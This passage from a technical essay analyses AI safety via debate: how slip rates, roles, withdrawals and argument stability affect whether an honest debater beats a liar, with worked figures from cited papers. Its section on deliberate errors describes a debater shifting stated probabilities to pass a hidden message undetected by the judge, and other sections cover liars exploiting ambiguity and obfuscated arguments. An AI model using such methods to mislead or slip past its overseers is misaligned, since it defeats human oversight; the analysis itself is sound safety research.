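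Even when slips cluster strongly along a path, the result for a blind liar changes very little. If a slip made the next one 12 times as likely and the overall rate stayed at 1%, a defender would get ten answers in a row right about 91% of the time instead of 90%. The difference is small because clustering mostly affects what happens after the first slip, when the defender has already lost the true side.

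Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found a much larger departure from independence. They tested 19 models on chains of 20 linked software tasks. The models' completion rate was 33 percentage points higher than their success rates on the separate tasks would predict if success on each task were independent. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which checks only the end result and the earlier tasks on which later ones depend, so a model can skip or botch some of the others and still pass. This resembles a debate in which the liar never visits the branch with the slip, and the leniency would disappear if the liar looked for slips.

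### When the liar errs too

These calculations assume that the liar never makes a mistake. In a more realistic model, both sides can make mistakes, so the true position can change hands several times before the judge decides. Suppose that at each level, the honest side loses the true position with probability $a$ if it holds it, and regains it with probability $b$ if the liar holds it. Both probabilities stay constant throughout the debate and include the chance that the opponent notices and uses a mistake.

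Let $h_t$ be the probability that the honest side holds the true position after $t$ levels. It can hold it at the next level by keeping it or by regaining it, so

$$h_{t+1} = (1-a)\,h_t + b\,(1-h_t) = b + (1-a-b)\,h_t.$$

Setting $h_{t+1}=h_t$ gives the level at which gains and losses balance, $h^* = b/(a+b)$. Subtracting $h^*$ from both sides of the equation shows that the distance from this balance shrinks by the same factor at every level:

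$$h_{t+1}-h^* = (1-a-b)\,(h_t-h^*).$$

The honest side starts with the true position, so $h_0=1$. After $d$ levels, it holds the true position with probability

$$h_d = \frac{b}{a+b} + \frac{a}{a+b}\,(1-a-b)^d.$$

| $a$ (honest side loses the true position) | $b$ (honest side regains it) | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
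| 1% | 5% | 92% | 83% | 83% |
| 5% | 1% | 62% | 17% | 17% |

At depth 10, if the honest side errs at 1%, raising the liar's error rate $b$ from zero to 5% adds only two points to the honest side's chance of ending with the true position. The liar's mistakes help only after the honest side has lost that position, and usually it hasn't. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in language models that revise their own answers. If most answers start out right, a small rate of making right answers wrong can cancel a much larger rate of correcting wrong ones. In the debate model, when the honest side holds the true position 95% of the time, $b$ must be 19 times $a$ just to prevent further decline.

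At depth 100, the outcome depends heavily on the liar's mistakes and very little on the starting position. Starting with a true position instead of a false one raises the honest side's chance of ending with the true one by only $(1-a-b)^d$. With $a$ and $b$ both at 1%, this head start is 82 percentage points at depth 10 and 13 points at depth 100. With $a$ at 1% and $b$ at 5%, it falls to about 0.2 points at depth 100. The honest debater then wins 83% of the time whether its opening claim was true or false, so the verdict reflects who makes fewer mistakes and provides almost no information about the original question.

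*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for a language model that answers a question repeatedly. Here $a$ is the chance that the model abandons a right answer, and $b$ is the chance that it corrects a wrong one. The researchers estimated both rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results across eight models and eight sets of questions. When the researchers changed the starting accuracy, the models still converged to the same final accuracy.

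This supports the assumption of constant rates for repeated revision, though only over five rounds and without an opponent. A debate could easily violate that assumption. Claims near the leaves may be simpler than claims near the root, which would make $a$ and $b$ fall with depth. A liar that finds a weak area can also keep the debate there. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's survival over many steps depends mainly on how often it detects and repairs its own errors. An honest debater that isn't allowed to take back an answer can't repair its errors this way, so $b$ depends on the liar making a mistake.

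### Which advantage lasts

The rates $a$ and $b$ depend on the debaters' roles as well as their skill, so they can differ even when the debaters are equally skilled. The defender keeps that role to the end, even after the true position changes hands. Let $D$ be the rate at which a defender with a true claim loses the true position by asserting a false sub-claim. Let $C$ be the rate at which a challenger facing a false claim loses the true position by disputing a true sub-claim.

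If the honest debater is the defender, then $a=D$ and $b=C$, and its chance of winning a deep debate tends towards $C/(C+D)$. If it is the challenger, the rates are swapped and the limit is $D/(C+D)$. With $D$ at 1% and $C$ at 5%, the honest debater's limit is 83% when it defends and 17% when it challenges, so the advantage comes from the role and not from honesty.

Irving and colleagues suggest running each debate twice with the roles exchanged, to cancel any benefit from moving first. In this model, that would also cancel the difference between $C$ and $D$. Over the two debates, the honest side's average chance of winning is

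$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(1-C-D)^d,$$

which falls towards one half as the debates get deeper. Between equally skilled debaters, the truth provides a head start that fades with every level.

The 2018 hope was that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, whoever holds the true position seldom loses it, so $C$ and $D$ are both small and the honest side's head start lasts longer. With both at 0.1%, the honest side wins 91% of debates at depth 100, the same as at depth 10 with rates of 1%. But the liar benefits equally once it holds the true position, and the honest side's win rate still approaches one half as depth grows.

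The limit exceeds one half only if the honest debater is better at defending a true position than the liar would be in the same role. It is hard to see why it would be, and obfuscated arguments suggest the opposite, since they can leave the liar with a true position that it can't lose. Training could give honest debaters an advantage by making them more careful, but nothing in the structure of the debate provides one.

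Shorter debates are safer because the slip rate they can tolerate falls with depth. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the honest side wins at least 90% of debates of depth $d$ as long as $a$ is no more than about $0.11/d$. This limit is about 1.1% per level at depth 10 and 0.55% at depth 20.

### Why depth can stay small

The depth of a debate usually grows much more slowly than the argument. If each level halves the argument, one with a thousand leaves needs 10 levels, one with a million needs 20 and one with a billion needs 30. With $a$ at 1% and $b$ at zero, the honest side wins 90%, 82% and 74% of these debates, respectively. For an argument with $N$ leaves, the honest side's chance of winning is $N^{-0.0145}$, which falls very slowly as $N$ grows. Even an argument that looks like one long chain, such as the record of a long computation, can be split this way.

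*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise by defining debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to always decide correctly when the honest debater plays perfectly. The paper proves that debates of reasonable length can settle exactly those problems for which this number grows at most logarithmically with the input length $n$. (These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra advice for each input length.) For an input of a million bits, the judge needs to read only about 20. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits in any debate.

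Their two main constructions give the honest side very different numbers of chances to make a mistake. Both concern a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one.

In one construction, the debaters walk through the circuit from its output to its inputs. Suppose the first debater claims that the output is 0 and the last gate is an AND gate. An AND gate gives 0 only if at least one of its inputs is 0, so the first debater points to an input and claims it is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, the second debater disputes the claim by pointing to one of the OR gate's inputs and claiming it is 1. They take turns this way until they reach a bit that the judge can look up. The judge reads one bit per level plus the final input bit.

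With alternating gates, an honest debater chooses at only half of the levels. While it holds the true position, the liar's choices at the other levels can't make it lose that position. At depth 10 and with a slip rate of 1% per choice, the honest side makes all five of its choices correctly $0.99^5$ of the time, or 95%. Foresight also helps the liar much less here. Since the honest side picks the branch at every other level, the liar can lead it to only $1+2+4+8+16=31$ different choices, and the chance that it would get all of them right is $0.99^{31}$, or 73%. (These percentages are not from the paper, which assumes debaters with unlimited ability.) An honest debater can also choose the reason it understands best when one good reason is enough to support a claim, but not when it must defend every part of the claim.

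This construction is inefficient for circuits that are deep but small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the other construction cross-examination, which here doesn't mean questioning an earlier copy of a debater. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's location, its value and the values of its two inputs, which takes $\log_2 s + 3$ bits for a circuit with $s$ gates, however deep the circuit is.

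The judge reads very little, but the honest defender has to write down $s$ correct values, and the liar sees all of them before choosing which one to challenge. With a slip rate of 1% and a thousand gates, the defender has about one chance in 23,000 of making no mistake. With a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, and the defender would need a slip rate of about one in ten million to win 90% of the time. Query complexity doesn't measure how much the defender must get right, because it counts only what the judge must read.

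Cross-examination is in effect a debate of depth 1 and enormous width. More moderate widths involve the same trade-off. An argument with 1,024 leaves could have width 2 and depth 10, or width 32 and depth 2. The wider tree has fewer levels at which the true position can pass from one debater to the other, but the defender shows 64 answers instead of 20. If the liar disputes any slip it sees, the defender's chance falls from 82% to 53%. A tree of width 4 and depth 5 requires 20 answers, the same number as the tree of width 2. Making a tree shallower therefore helps an honest defender only if the splits stay narrow or the liar can't check all the answers shown.

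Some debates are deep however the debaters split them. Counting the primes among all numbers of up to 100 bits takes 100 halvings, because there are $2^{100}$ numbers. Depth is logarithmic in the size of the tree, but the tree is exponentially larger than the written question. If the honest side slips at a rate of 1% per level and the liar never errs, the honest side would win 37% of such debates.

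Halving also fails for simulations that involve chance. Irving and colleagues note that a liar could choose the random events so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. The honest side might then find no false step to dispute at any depth, even if it makes no mistakes.

### Longer debates that lead away from the truth

Errors can also make long debates harmful in a model of ordinary discussion, though for a different reason. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models two people discussing a few propositions. Each person accepts or rejects every proposition, so with three propositions there are eight possible positions, one of which is entirely true. An argument such as "$p$, therefore $q$" rules out every position in which $p$ is true and $q$ is false. If an argument rules out someone's position, they move to the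 nearest remaining one. Both people want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds.

If all arguments are valid, none of them rules out the true position, and the discussion tends to bring people closer to it. Handfield and colleagues add an error parameter $\alpha$. When a debater has both valid and invalid arguments available, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the invalid ones relative to the valid ones. When only invalid arguments are left, the debater makes one with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise passes. An invalid argument permanently rules out the true position, and later arguments can push people even further from the truth.

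Without errors, the most accurate pairs are those in which both people keep making arguments that refute their own current positions. Less argumentative pairs do better in long discussions when people make errors, because they tend to run out of arguments and stop. The argumentative pair continues until only one position is left, and may discard the correct one by mistake. When errors are common, refusing to debate is often the best strategy for someone who dislikes changing their mind.

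The permanent loss of the true position resembles the case $b=0$ in recursive debate, but here someone who loses it can still be right about two of the three propositions. The model also has no judge, no debater assigned to lie and no single disputed path. Accuracy declines only because people keep arguing. Invalid arguments occur at random among those that fit a person's strategy, and no opponent tries to turn them into a win.

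Extra length does less harm in a model of cooperating language models. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that if an agent's neighbours believe in the right answer as strongly on average as the agent does, another round of discussion leaves the agent's expected belief in that answer unchanged. In an adversarial debate between equally skilled sides, by contrast, every extra level reduces the honest side's head start.

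A recursive debate that stops early leaves the judge with a larger claim to settle. With $a$ at 1%, stopping one level sooner lowers the honest side's chance of a decisive mistake by about one percentage point, so it is worthwhile only if the judge's own error rate rises by less than that.

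## Rules that allow small errors

In the debates described so far, an answer is either right or wrong, so a debater loses even if its answer is almost right. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which the defender states probabilities and the judge ignores small errors in them. The paper calls this debate doubly efficient because the honest debaters need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less.

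The judge in the 2018 theorem always gives the same answer to the same question, unlike people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed noisy human judgement first among the problems with the earlier theory when they presented their work at the ICML conference in 2024. In the paper's main example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so the correct answer at that step is a probability, the share of people who would say yes.

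The instructions define a computation of $T$ steps. The defender claims that it ends in "yes" with probability at least 2/3. (The theorem covers only questions where the true probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3.) The debate runs as follows:

1. The defender goes through the computation one step at a time and states the probability that each step comes out as "yes", given the steps before it.
2. The debaters draw the outcome of the step together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep the part after the decimal point. If the result is no larger than the stated probability, the outcome is "yes".
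3. The challenger may stop the debate at any step.
4. If it does, the judge puts that one step to human raters many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with the stated probability. The challenger wins if the difference reaches a fixed margin. Otherwise the defender wins.
5. If the challenger never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step decides it.

The joint draw deals with simulations that involve chance, a problem Irving and colleagues had left open. If either debater picks its number at random, the outcome is random, so the liar can't choose it.

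### Why the small errors don't add up

The margin lets a defender be slightly wrong at every step. In a computation of a thousand steps, errors of a thousandth each could add up to a completely different answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude this with a condition on the computation. Let $M$ be the computation, $\mathcal{O}$ the human raters, and $\mathcal{O}'$ any other set of raters. $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz if, for every question $x$,

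$$\left|P[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-P[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\right| \le K\,\max_z\left|P[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-P[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\right|.$$

Here $z$ runs over everything the computation might ask the raters. If no single answer changes in probability by more than $\varepsilon$, the final answer changes in probability by at most $K\varepsilon$, however many steps there are. (A related condition, the stability of a decomposition, limits how far errors in the sub-claims can change the answer at a single split.)

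The protocol uses a precision parameter $d' = \lceil 150K \rceil$, which is unrelated to the depth $d$. The judge uses a margin of $1/(4d')$ and collects $192\,d'^2 \ln 100$ answers from raters. If every stated probability is within $1/d'$ of the truth, the final probability is off by at most $K/d' \le 1/150$.

The table applies these formulas to three simple computations, invented for illustration.

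| Computation | $K$ | Judge's margin | Answers the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of 100 studies at random and ask whether it found a benefit | 1 | 1/600 | 20 million |
| Ask one question 101 times, with opinion almost evenly split, and take the majority | about 8 | 1/4,800 | 1.3 billion |
| Ask 100 questions, each almost certain to get a "yes", and require all of them to | 100 | 1/60,000 | 200 billion |

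The last computation uses the AND rule, so one wrong answer can change its result and the margin has to be very small. In general, $K$ can be as large as roughly $T$, but the protocol reduces the judge's work only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

Collecting 20 million human answers to settle one debate is hardly practical, although the number doesn't grow with the length of the computation. The constants are loose, and a sharper standard inequality (Hoeffding's) would reduce the number to about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a program for verifying proofs, with somewhat different constants, and they advise readers in doubt to trust the Lean constants. But any version needs a great many answers, because measuring a probability to within half the margin takes four times as many.

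### What the margin covers

For $K=1$, the proof assumes an honest defender whose stated probabilities are within 1/1,200 of the truth. That is half the judge's margin, and the other half allows for the judge's sampling error. If a lying challenger stops this defender at any step, the defender wins at least 98% of the time.

An honest challenger makes its own estimate at each step and stops the debate only if the defender's figure differs from that estimate by at least 1/300, twice the judge's margin. It can safely let smaller errors pass because the Lipschitz condition limits their total effect. It can stop at any step with a large enough error, even if another step has a larger one. In a recursive debate, by contrast, a challenger can lose by disputing the wrong sub-claim at any level.

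With these rules, the honest side wins at least 60% of debates in either role. Most of its losses come from the computation itself, which may give the wrong answer almost a third of the time. By a standard approximation, repeating the debate about 65 times and taking the majority verdict would raise that win rate from 60% to 95% if the errors are independent.

The rules tolerate errors according to their size, not their number, and the permitted size is tiny. If the right probability is 0.60, a defender that states 0.62 is off by 12 times the permitted amount and will almost certainly lose if the challenger stops there. Few human forecasters could tell a 60% chance from a 62% one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming the debaters are too powerful, and leave open whether debaters that understand human judgement only approximately would be good enough.

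The proof allows an honest defender at most a one in $50T$ chance of exceeding the permitted error at each step, or one in 50,000 if there are 1,000 steps. This is stricter than necessary. Under the same bounds, the defender would still win more than half of its debates if it made one such error per 3,900 steps, or about one in every four debates of 1,000 steps. This calculation assumes that a liar spots every such error, which it can do because it sees each stated probability before deciding whether to stop.

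This protocol requires the defender to write out all $T$ steps of the argument and an honest challenger to recompute them. In a recursive debate of depth 10 and width 2, by contrast, the defender states only 20 of 2,046 sub-claims. Because every step must be written out, the theorem covers only arguments that a person could in principle check by reading them from beginning to end, which excludes counting the primes of up to 100 bits one by one. The protocol's advantage is that an honest challenger can locate a large error, which it often can't do in an obfuscated argument.

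Under this protocol, a challenger's errors also matter more after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate then, but without human raters, and would trust the defender's answer unless the challenger stops the debate. A challenger that misses a large error then lets a false answer through, and one that stops a sound argument blocks a true answer, with no judge to correct either mistake.

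### Errors made on purpose

A debater can also use the margin deliberately. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a defender that wants both to win and to convey information of its own choosing. In the paper's example, a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, the defender can prove that it is while selecting evidence that suggests the cause was neglected maintenance, even though nobody asked about the cause.

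In their formal version, the defender shifts all its stated probabilities slightly up or down depending on the message. No single step reveals the message, but information about it accumulates over the debate. They prove that if the shift is below $1/(16d')$, or 1/2,400 for $K=1$, the defender's chance of winning against an honest challenger stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's chance of ending in "yes".

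Small errors can carry a message only slowly. With a shift of 1/2,400 and steps about as likely to come out "yes" as "no", a reader would need the outcomes of roughly 1.4 million steps to guess a yes-or-no message correctly 84% of the time, by a rough calculation that is not in the paper. The verdict remains as reliable as before. This result matters because the judge can't tell from one step whether a small error is accidental or deliberate.

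Over many steps, random errors largely cancel while a deliberate shift doesn't. Holland and colleagues therefore propose another kind of challenge, in which the challenger claims that the defender's probabilities over the last $W$ steps lean in one direction. The judge resamples each of these steps, averages the signed differences, and rules against the defender if the average is at least $1/(4d'\sqrt{W})$. A defender without a lean still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while one with a persistent shift of $1/(d'\sqrt{W})$ or more wins less than 1% of the time.

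To catch a shift of $1/(16d')$, the window has to cover 256 steps. For $K=1$, the judge would then need about 11 billion answers instead of 20 million. The check also reduces how much error an honest defender can make without losing. If the defender is always slightly overconfident without knowing it, its errors also go in one direction. With a 256-step window, it would lose for a constant error of 0.04 percentage points, which the single-step rule would have allowed.

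### Questioning a copy

In cross-examination, a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent. This is easy to arrange with a language model by removing the later messages from its input. Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to counter liars who exploit ambiguous wording. In one of their physics debates, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that water spills over. If it includes the air, its displacement doesn't increase. The liar can switch to whichever meaning suits the current challenge.

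A copy from before the challenge has no information about which meaning will be useful. If the copies consistently choose one meaning, the honest debater can identify which step to attack, and if they don't, it can show the judge the contradiction. This should also help an honest debater that worded a true claim badly. Its claim had one intended meaning, so its copies should all give the same explanation.

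Random slips are still a problem. As calculated earlier, a liar that asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting a slip it can quote from an honest copy that errs in 5% of its answers. A commenter on the writeup proposed that a debater should win outright if its opponent and the opponent's partner answer a question differently. The same commenter then pointed out that two honest partners could disagree if a question were obscure and irrelevant enough.

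A margin would help here too. Suppose the judge sees all ten answers and counts a debater as inconsistent only if at least three disagree with the rest. An honest debater that errs 5% of the time would then fail the test in only about 1% of cases. A liar whose copies choose one meaning 60% of the time and the other 40% would fail it in 82%. The rule would not protect against an error that all ten copies repeat.

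### Taking back a mistake

The 2018 rules forbid an honest debater from withdrawing a mistake it notices. Barnes and colleagues let debaters concede objections, and they also suggested a form of backtracking for debates between people, who can't be copied. If a debater answers a question in a way its opponent didn't expect, the debate returns to the round the question was about, the debater settles on an answer, and the opponent may change its later moves. They warn that this requires good faith, because a debater that expects to lose could backtrack repeatedly to stall the debate.

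The same difficulty applies to withdrawal in general. If the challenger finds a lying defender's false sub-claim, the defender can withdraw the split and hide the falsehood elsewhere. With unlimited withdrawals, the defender can repeat this until the challenger makes a mistake.

A simple calculation shows that the honest defender needs far fewer withdrawals. Suppose a debate has depth 10 and width 2, and the honest side has a 1% chance of slipping on each answer as defender or each choice as challenger, while the liar never slips. After a withdrawal, the defender splits the same claim again. The honest defender recognizes a slip once the liar disputes it, and the lying defender withdraws whenever it can.

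| Withdrawals allowed per debate | Honest defender of a true claim wins | Lying defender of a false claim wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 10% |
| 1 | 98% | 10% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 11% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 67% |
| unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Allowing one withdrawal removes most of the honest defender's losses and raises the liar's chance of winning by less than one percentage point. A low limit on withdrawals therefore seems better than banning them or allowing any number. These figures somewhat overstate how well the honest side does, because a liar can learn from each withdrawal where the challenger is weak, and an honest defender can't fix a mistake that it doesn't recognize or would make again.

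A penalty for each withdrawal would have a similar effect. In this model, when the challenger has found the false sub-claim, withdrawing raises the liar's chance of winning by at most 1 percentage point, which is the chance that the challenger slips on the extra choice. The liar therefore gains nothing by withdrawing if the penalty is more than 1% of the value of a win. The honest defender would accept a much larger penalty, because it is certain to lose if it keeps the false sub-claim and has at least an 80% chance of winning if it replaces it. As a fraction of the value of a win, the penalty has to exceed the challenger's slip rate, so it may have to be very large on questions where the challenger can do little better than guess.

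A small penalty for admitted mistakes would also help with a training problem that Barnes and colleagues describe. They worry that debaters may have trouble learning to be honest if judges reward only perfect honesty and give no credit for being less dishonest. With the penalty, a debater that admits a mistake would score better than one that defends it and loses the debate. Judges would also need new instructions, since under the current ones they might treat a withdrawal as evidence of a lie.

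Withdrawals by the challenger need a tighter rule. Going back would let an honest challenger that has disputed a true sub-claim dispute the other one instead, but it could also let a lying challenger search the tree for a mistake. If the liar can follow one path to the end, then return to the top and follow another, the honest defender has to get 38 answers right instead of 20, and its chance of winning falls from 82% to 68%. With unlimited returns, the liar could visit all 2,046 sub-claims, which would give it the same advantage as foreseeing every mistake. If the challenger may take back only its latest choice, and only once, the defender has to get 22 answers right and wins 80% of the time.

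## Arguments that hold when some sub-claims are wrong

Another way to protect an honest debater from its mistakes, besides changing the rules, is to use arguments whose conclusions hold even when a few sub-claims are wrong. Suppose a claim depends on whether a majority of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. The claim still holds if 16 of those 66 turn out to be flawed, because the remaining 50 are a majority. A proof in 99 steps, by contrast, fails if any step is wrong.

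Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Take a claim whose sub-claims have the right answers $z_1,\ldots,z_q$, and let $M$ be the aggregation rule. Now replace the right answers with answers $z'_1,\ldots,z'_q$ that may contain random errors. The split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every pattern of errors,

$$P[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \varepsilon \text{ for each } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

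If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, so an argument with a small $\rho$ is robust.

For an AND of $q$ true sub-claims, $\rho = q$. In the worst error pattern, exactly one sub-claim is wrong, and each is equally likely to be that one. Each sub-claim is then wrong with probability only $1/q$, but the conclusion is always wrong.

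When a conclusion depends on a majority, the worst case is errors that occur together in groups just large enough to change the result. If 66 of 99 papers are in favour, 17 errors among them will change it. Suppose exactly 17 of the 66, chosen at random each time, are wrong. Then each of those papers is wrong with probability 17/66 and the conclusion is always wrong, so $\rho = 66/17$, or about 3.9. With two thirds in favour, $\rho$ approaches 4 as the collection grows. If only 50 of 99 papers are in favour, one error changes the result and $\rho$ is 50.

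| Rule and right answers | Errors needed to change the conclusion | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| AND of 2, both true | 1 | 2 |
| AND of 99, all true | 1 | 99 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 50 |
| Majority, 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority, 99 of 99 in favour | 50 | 2.0 |

The value of $\rho$ depends on the answers as well as the rule. If an AND claim is false and the defender says so, $\rho$ is 1, because the conclusion changes only if the answer to every false sub-claim changes. This makes an argument that a proof is wrong very stable, unlike an argument that a proof is right, which is very unstable.

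The phrase "every pattern of errors" matters because errors may have a common cause. Suppose each of the 66 supporting papers has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the majority changes about once in 5,000 cases. If all the papers rely on the same faulty dataset and fail together, the majority changes in 10% of cases. In the worst pattern, where flaws come in groups of 17, it changes in 39%. An unreviewed forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, points out that inspecting papers one at a time can't distinguish independent flaws from shared ones. By its formula, if errors have a correlation of 0.01, no number of votes is worth more than 100 independent ones.

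The post was responding to an earlier version of the theory. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposed making arguments stable by taking majority votes over independent pieces of evidence, a method that goes back to John von Neumann. It left open how a judge could tell that the evidence is independent. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error in 2026. The corrected definition limits only how often each individual sub-claim is wrong and allows any correlation between errors.

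Nobody knows how many useful arguments are stable. In the discussion under the 2025 post, Barnes objected that requiring stability rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She also suggested that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that arguments divide into precise ones, such as mathematical proofs, which a proof-checking program can handle, and looser ones, which combine many observations and can be left to debate.

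### How to choose which sub-claim to check

Stability has an equivalent in query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in it changes the conclusion. Give each sensitive block $B$ a weight $w_B \ge 0$. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that puts no more than 1 on any sub-claim:

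$$\max \sum_B w_B \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \text{ for every sub-claim } i.$$

This is a linear program, and its solution also gives the worst pattern of errors. If the weights sum to $\rho$, dividing each by $\rho$ turns them into probabilities. Choosing a block at random with these probabilities and making all its sub-claims wrong always changes the conclusion, yet each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most $1/\rho$.

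Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. The dual here spreads weight over the sub-claims so that every sensitive block receives at least 1 in total, using as little weight as possible. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first problem as packing blocks and the second as hitting them. If there are enough errors to change the conclusion, a checker that picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its dual weight has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a wrong one.

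Suppose, as an invented example, that a medical claim holds if the trial data are genuine and at least two of three statistical tests confirm the effect. All four sub-claims are true. The conclusion changes if the data are fake or if any two tests are wrong. The smallest total weight that covers these cases is $\rho = 2.5$, with 1 on the data and 1/2 on each test. The checker should therefore examine the data 40% of the time and each test 20% of the time, which gives it at least a 40% chance of picking one of the errors that change the conclusion, whichever they are.

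### A debate that samples sub-claims

Li and colleagues designed a debate protocol that uses these weights. The debaters agree in advance on an aggregation rule, a depth $d$ and a limit $\rho$.

1. The defender answers the question.
2. It splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims and answers each of them. It loses immediately if the rule, applied to these answers, doesn't return the answer it gave for the claim.
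3. The challenger computes the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at the defender's answers. If it is above $\rho$, the defender loses immediately.
4. Otherwise the challenger picks one sub-claim at random, using the dual weights as probabilities. The debate continues with that sub-claim and the defender's answer to it.
5. After $d$ levels, the judge answers the remaining claim. The defender wins if its answer agrees with the judge's.

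The challenger uses only the rule and the defender's answers, so it doesn't need to identify the false sub-claim or even understand what the sub-claims are about.

Suppose only 49 of the 99 papers support a claim and a liar says that most of them do. If the liar says 66 papers support it, at least 17 of those answers are false, and the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 26%. If the liar says all 99 support it, the probability rises to 51%. The liar would prefer to say 50, which takes only one false answer, but with $\rho$ set at 4 it would then lose at step 3.

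The same reasoning proves the general result. Suppose the defender's answer to the current claim is false and its split passes both checks. Let $B$ be the set of sub-claims the defender answered wrongly. The rule returns the false answer given the defender's answers, but would return the right one if every answer in $B$ were corrected, so $B$ is a sensitive block. The dual weights put at least 1 on $B$ out of a total of at most $\rho$, so the challenger picks a wrongly answered sub-claim with probability at least $1/\rho$. The defender is then in the same position one level down. After $d$ levels, a false answer has reached the judge with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, unless the defender failed a check and lost sooner.

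When $\rho = 4$, a single debate is guaranteed only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer at depth 3, and about a 1 in a million chance at depth 10. Li and colleagues therefore run the debate many times. For a question of length $n$ and debates of depth $d$, on the order of $\rho^d \log n$ debates make it very unlikely that a false answer survives them all.

This can still save a lot of work. A tree of depth 3 with 99 papers or sub-claims at each split has about 970,000 leaves. If two thirds are in favour at every split, a debate catches a false answer at least one time in 59. By contrast, a proof with about a million steps, split in half 20 times, has $\rho = 2$ at each level. A debate is then guaranteed to catch a false answer only one time in a million, which is no better than checking a random step. The halving tree's lower $\rho$ is misleading because each split covers only two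 sub-claims.

Obfuscated arguments cause no extra difficulty here, since the challenger never tries to locate the flaw. But the protocol doesn't make the prime-number example any easier. The liar's claim that none of $q$ intervals contains a factor is an AND of $q$ sub-claims, so $\rho$ equals $q$ and the challenger still has to guess. If the limit on $\rho$ is below $q$, the liar loses immediately, but so does an honest defender who has no better argument for a number that really is prime.

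### Why more clever checking doesn't help much

Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no other way of checking can do much better, even though the catch rate looks low. They treat the judge and an honest challenger as one checker, which can see the complete tree and exchange any messages with the defender. The checker can learn about human judgement only by asking for the answer to a particular leaf, which they call black-box access. The leaves must all be different questions, because if they were copies of one question, a single answer would settle them all.

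Suppose every split in a tree of depth $d$ has a fractional block sensitivity of at least $\rho$. However a checker distributes its $m$ questions over the leaves, there is a set of leaves that would reverse the conclusion if their answers were flipped, but that receives on average at most a fraction $\rho^{-d}$ of the questions. Consider a second world in which the human answers on exactly those leaves are the opposite. The checker gets the same answers in both worlds unless it asks about one of those leaves, so it can tell the worlds apart with an advantage of at most $m\rho^{-d}$. To be right at least 90% of the time in either world, it has to ask at least $0.8\rho^d$ questions. When $\rho$ is 4, that is 52 questions at depth 3 and about 840,000 at depth 10.

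Nested majorities show why the number grows so quickly. Errors in a sixth of the papers can overturn a two-thirds majority, and each of those papers may rest on a two-thirds majority of its own, and so on down. At depth 10, errors in about one in a million of the supporting leaves can reverse the conclusion if they are in the right places, even though the argument is robust at every level.

The bound counts questions asked by both the challenger and the judge, so it doesn't rule out a challenger that can recognize false sub-claims without asking anyone. Li and colleagues suggest looking for protocols that use the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the defender. Structure in human judgement could also help, but they doubt that the strongest known methods would carry over to people, because those methods would require something like reading the code that produces a person's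 judgements.

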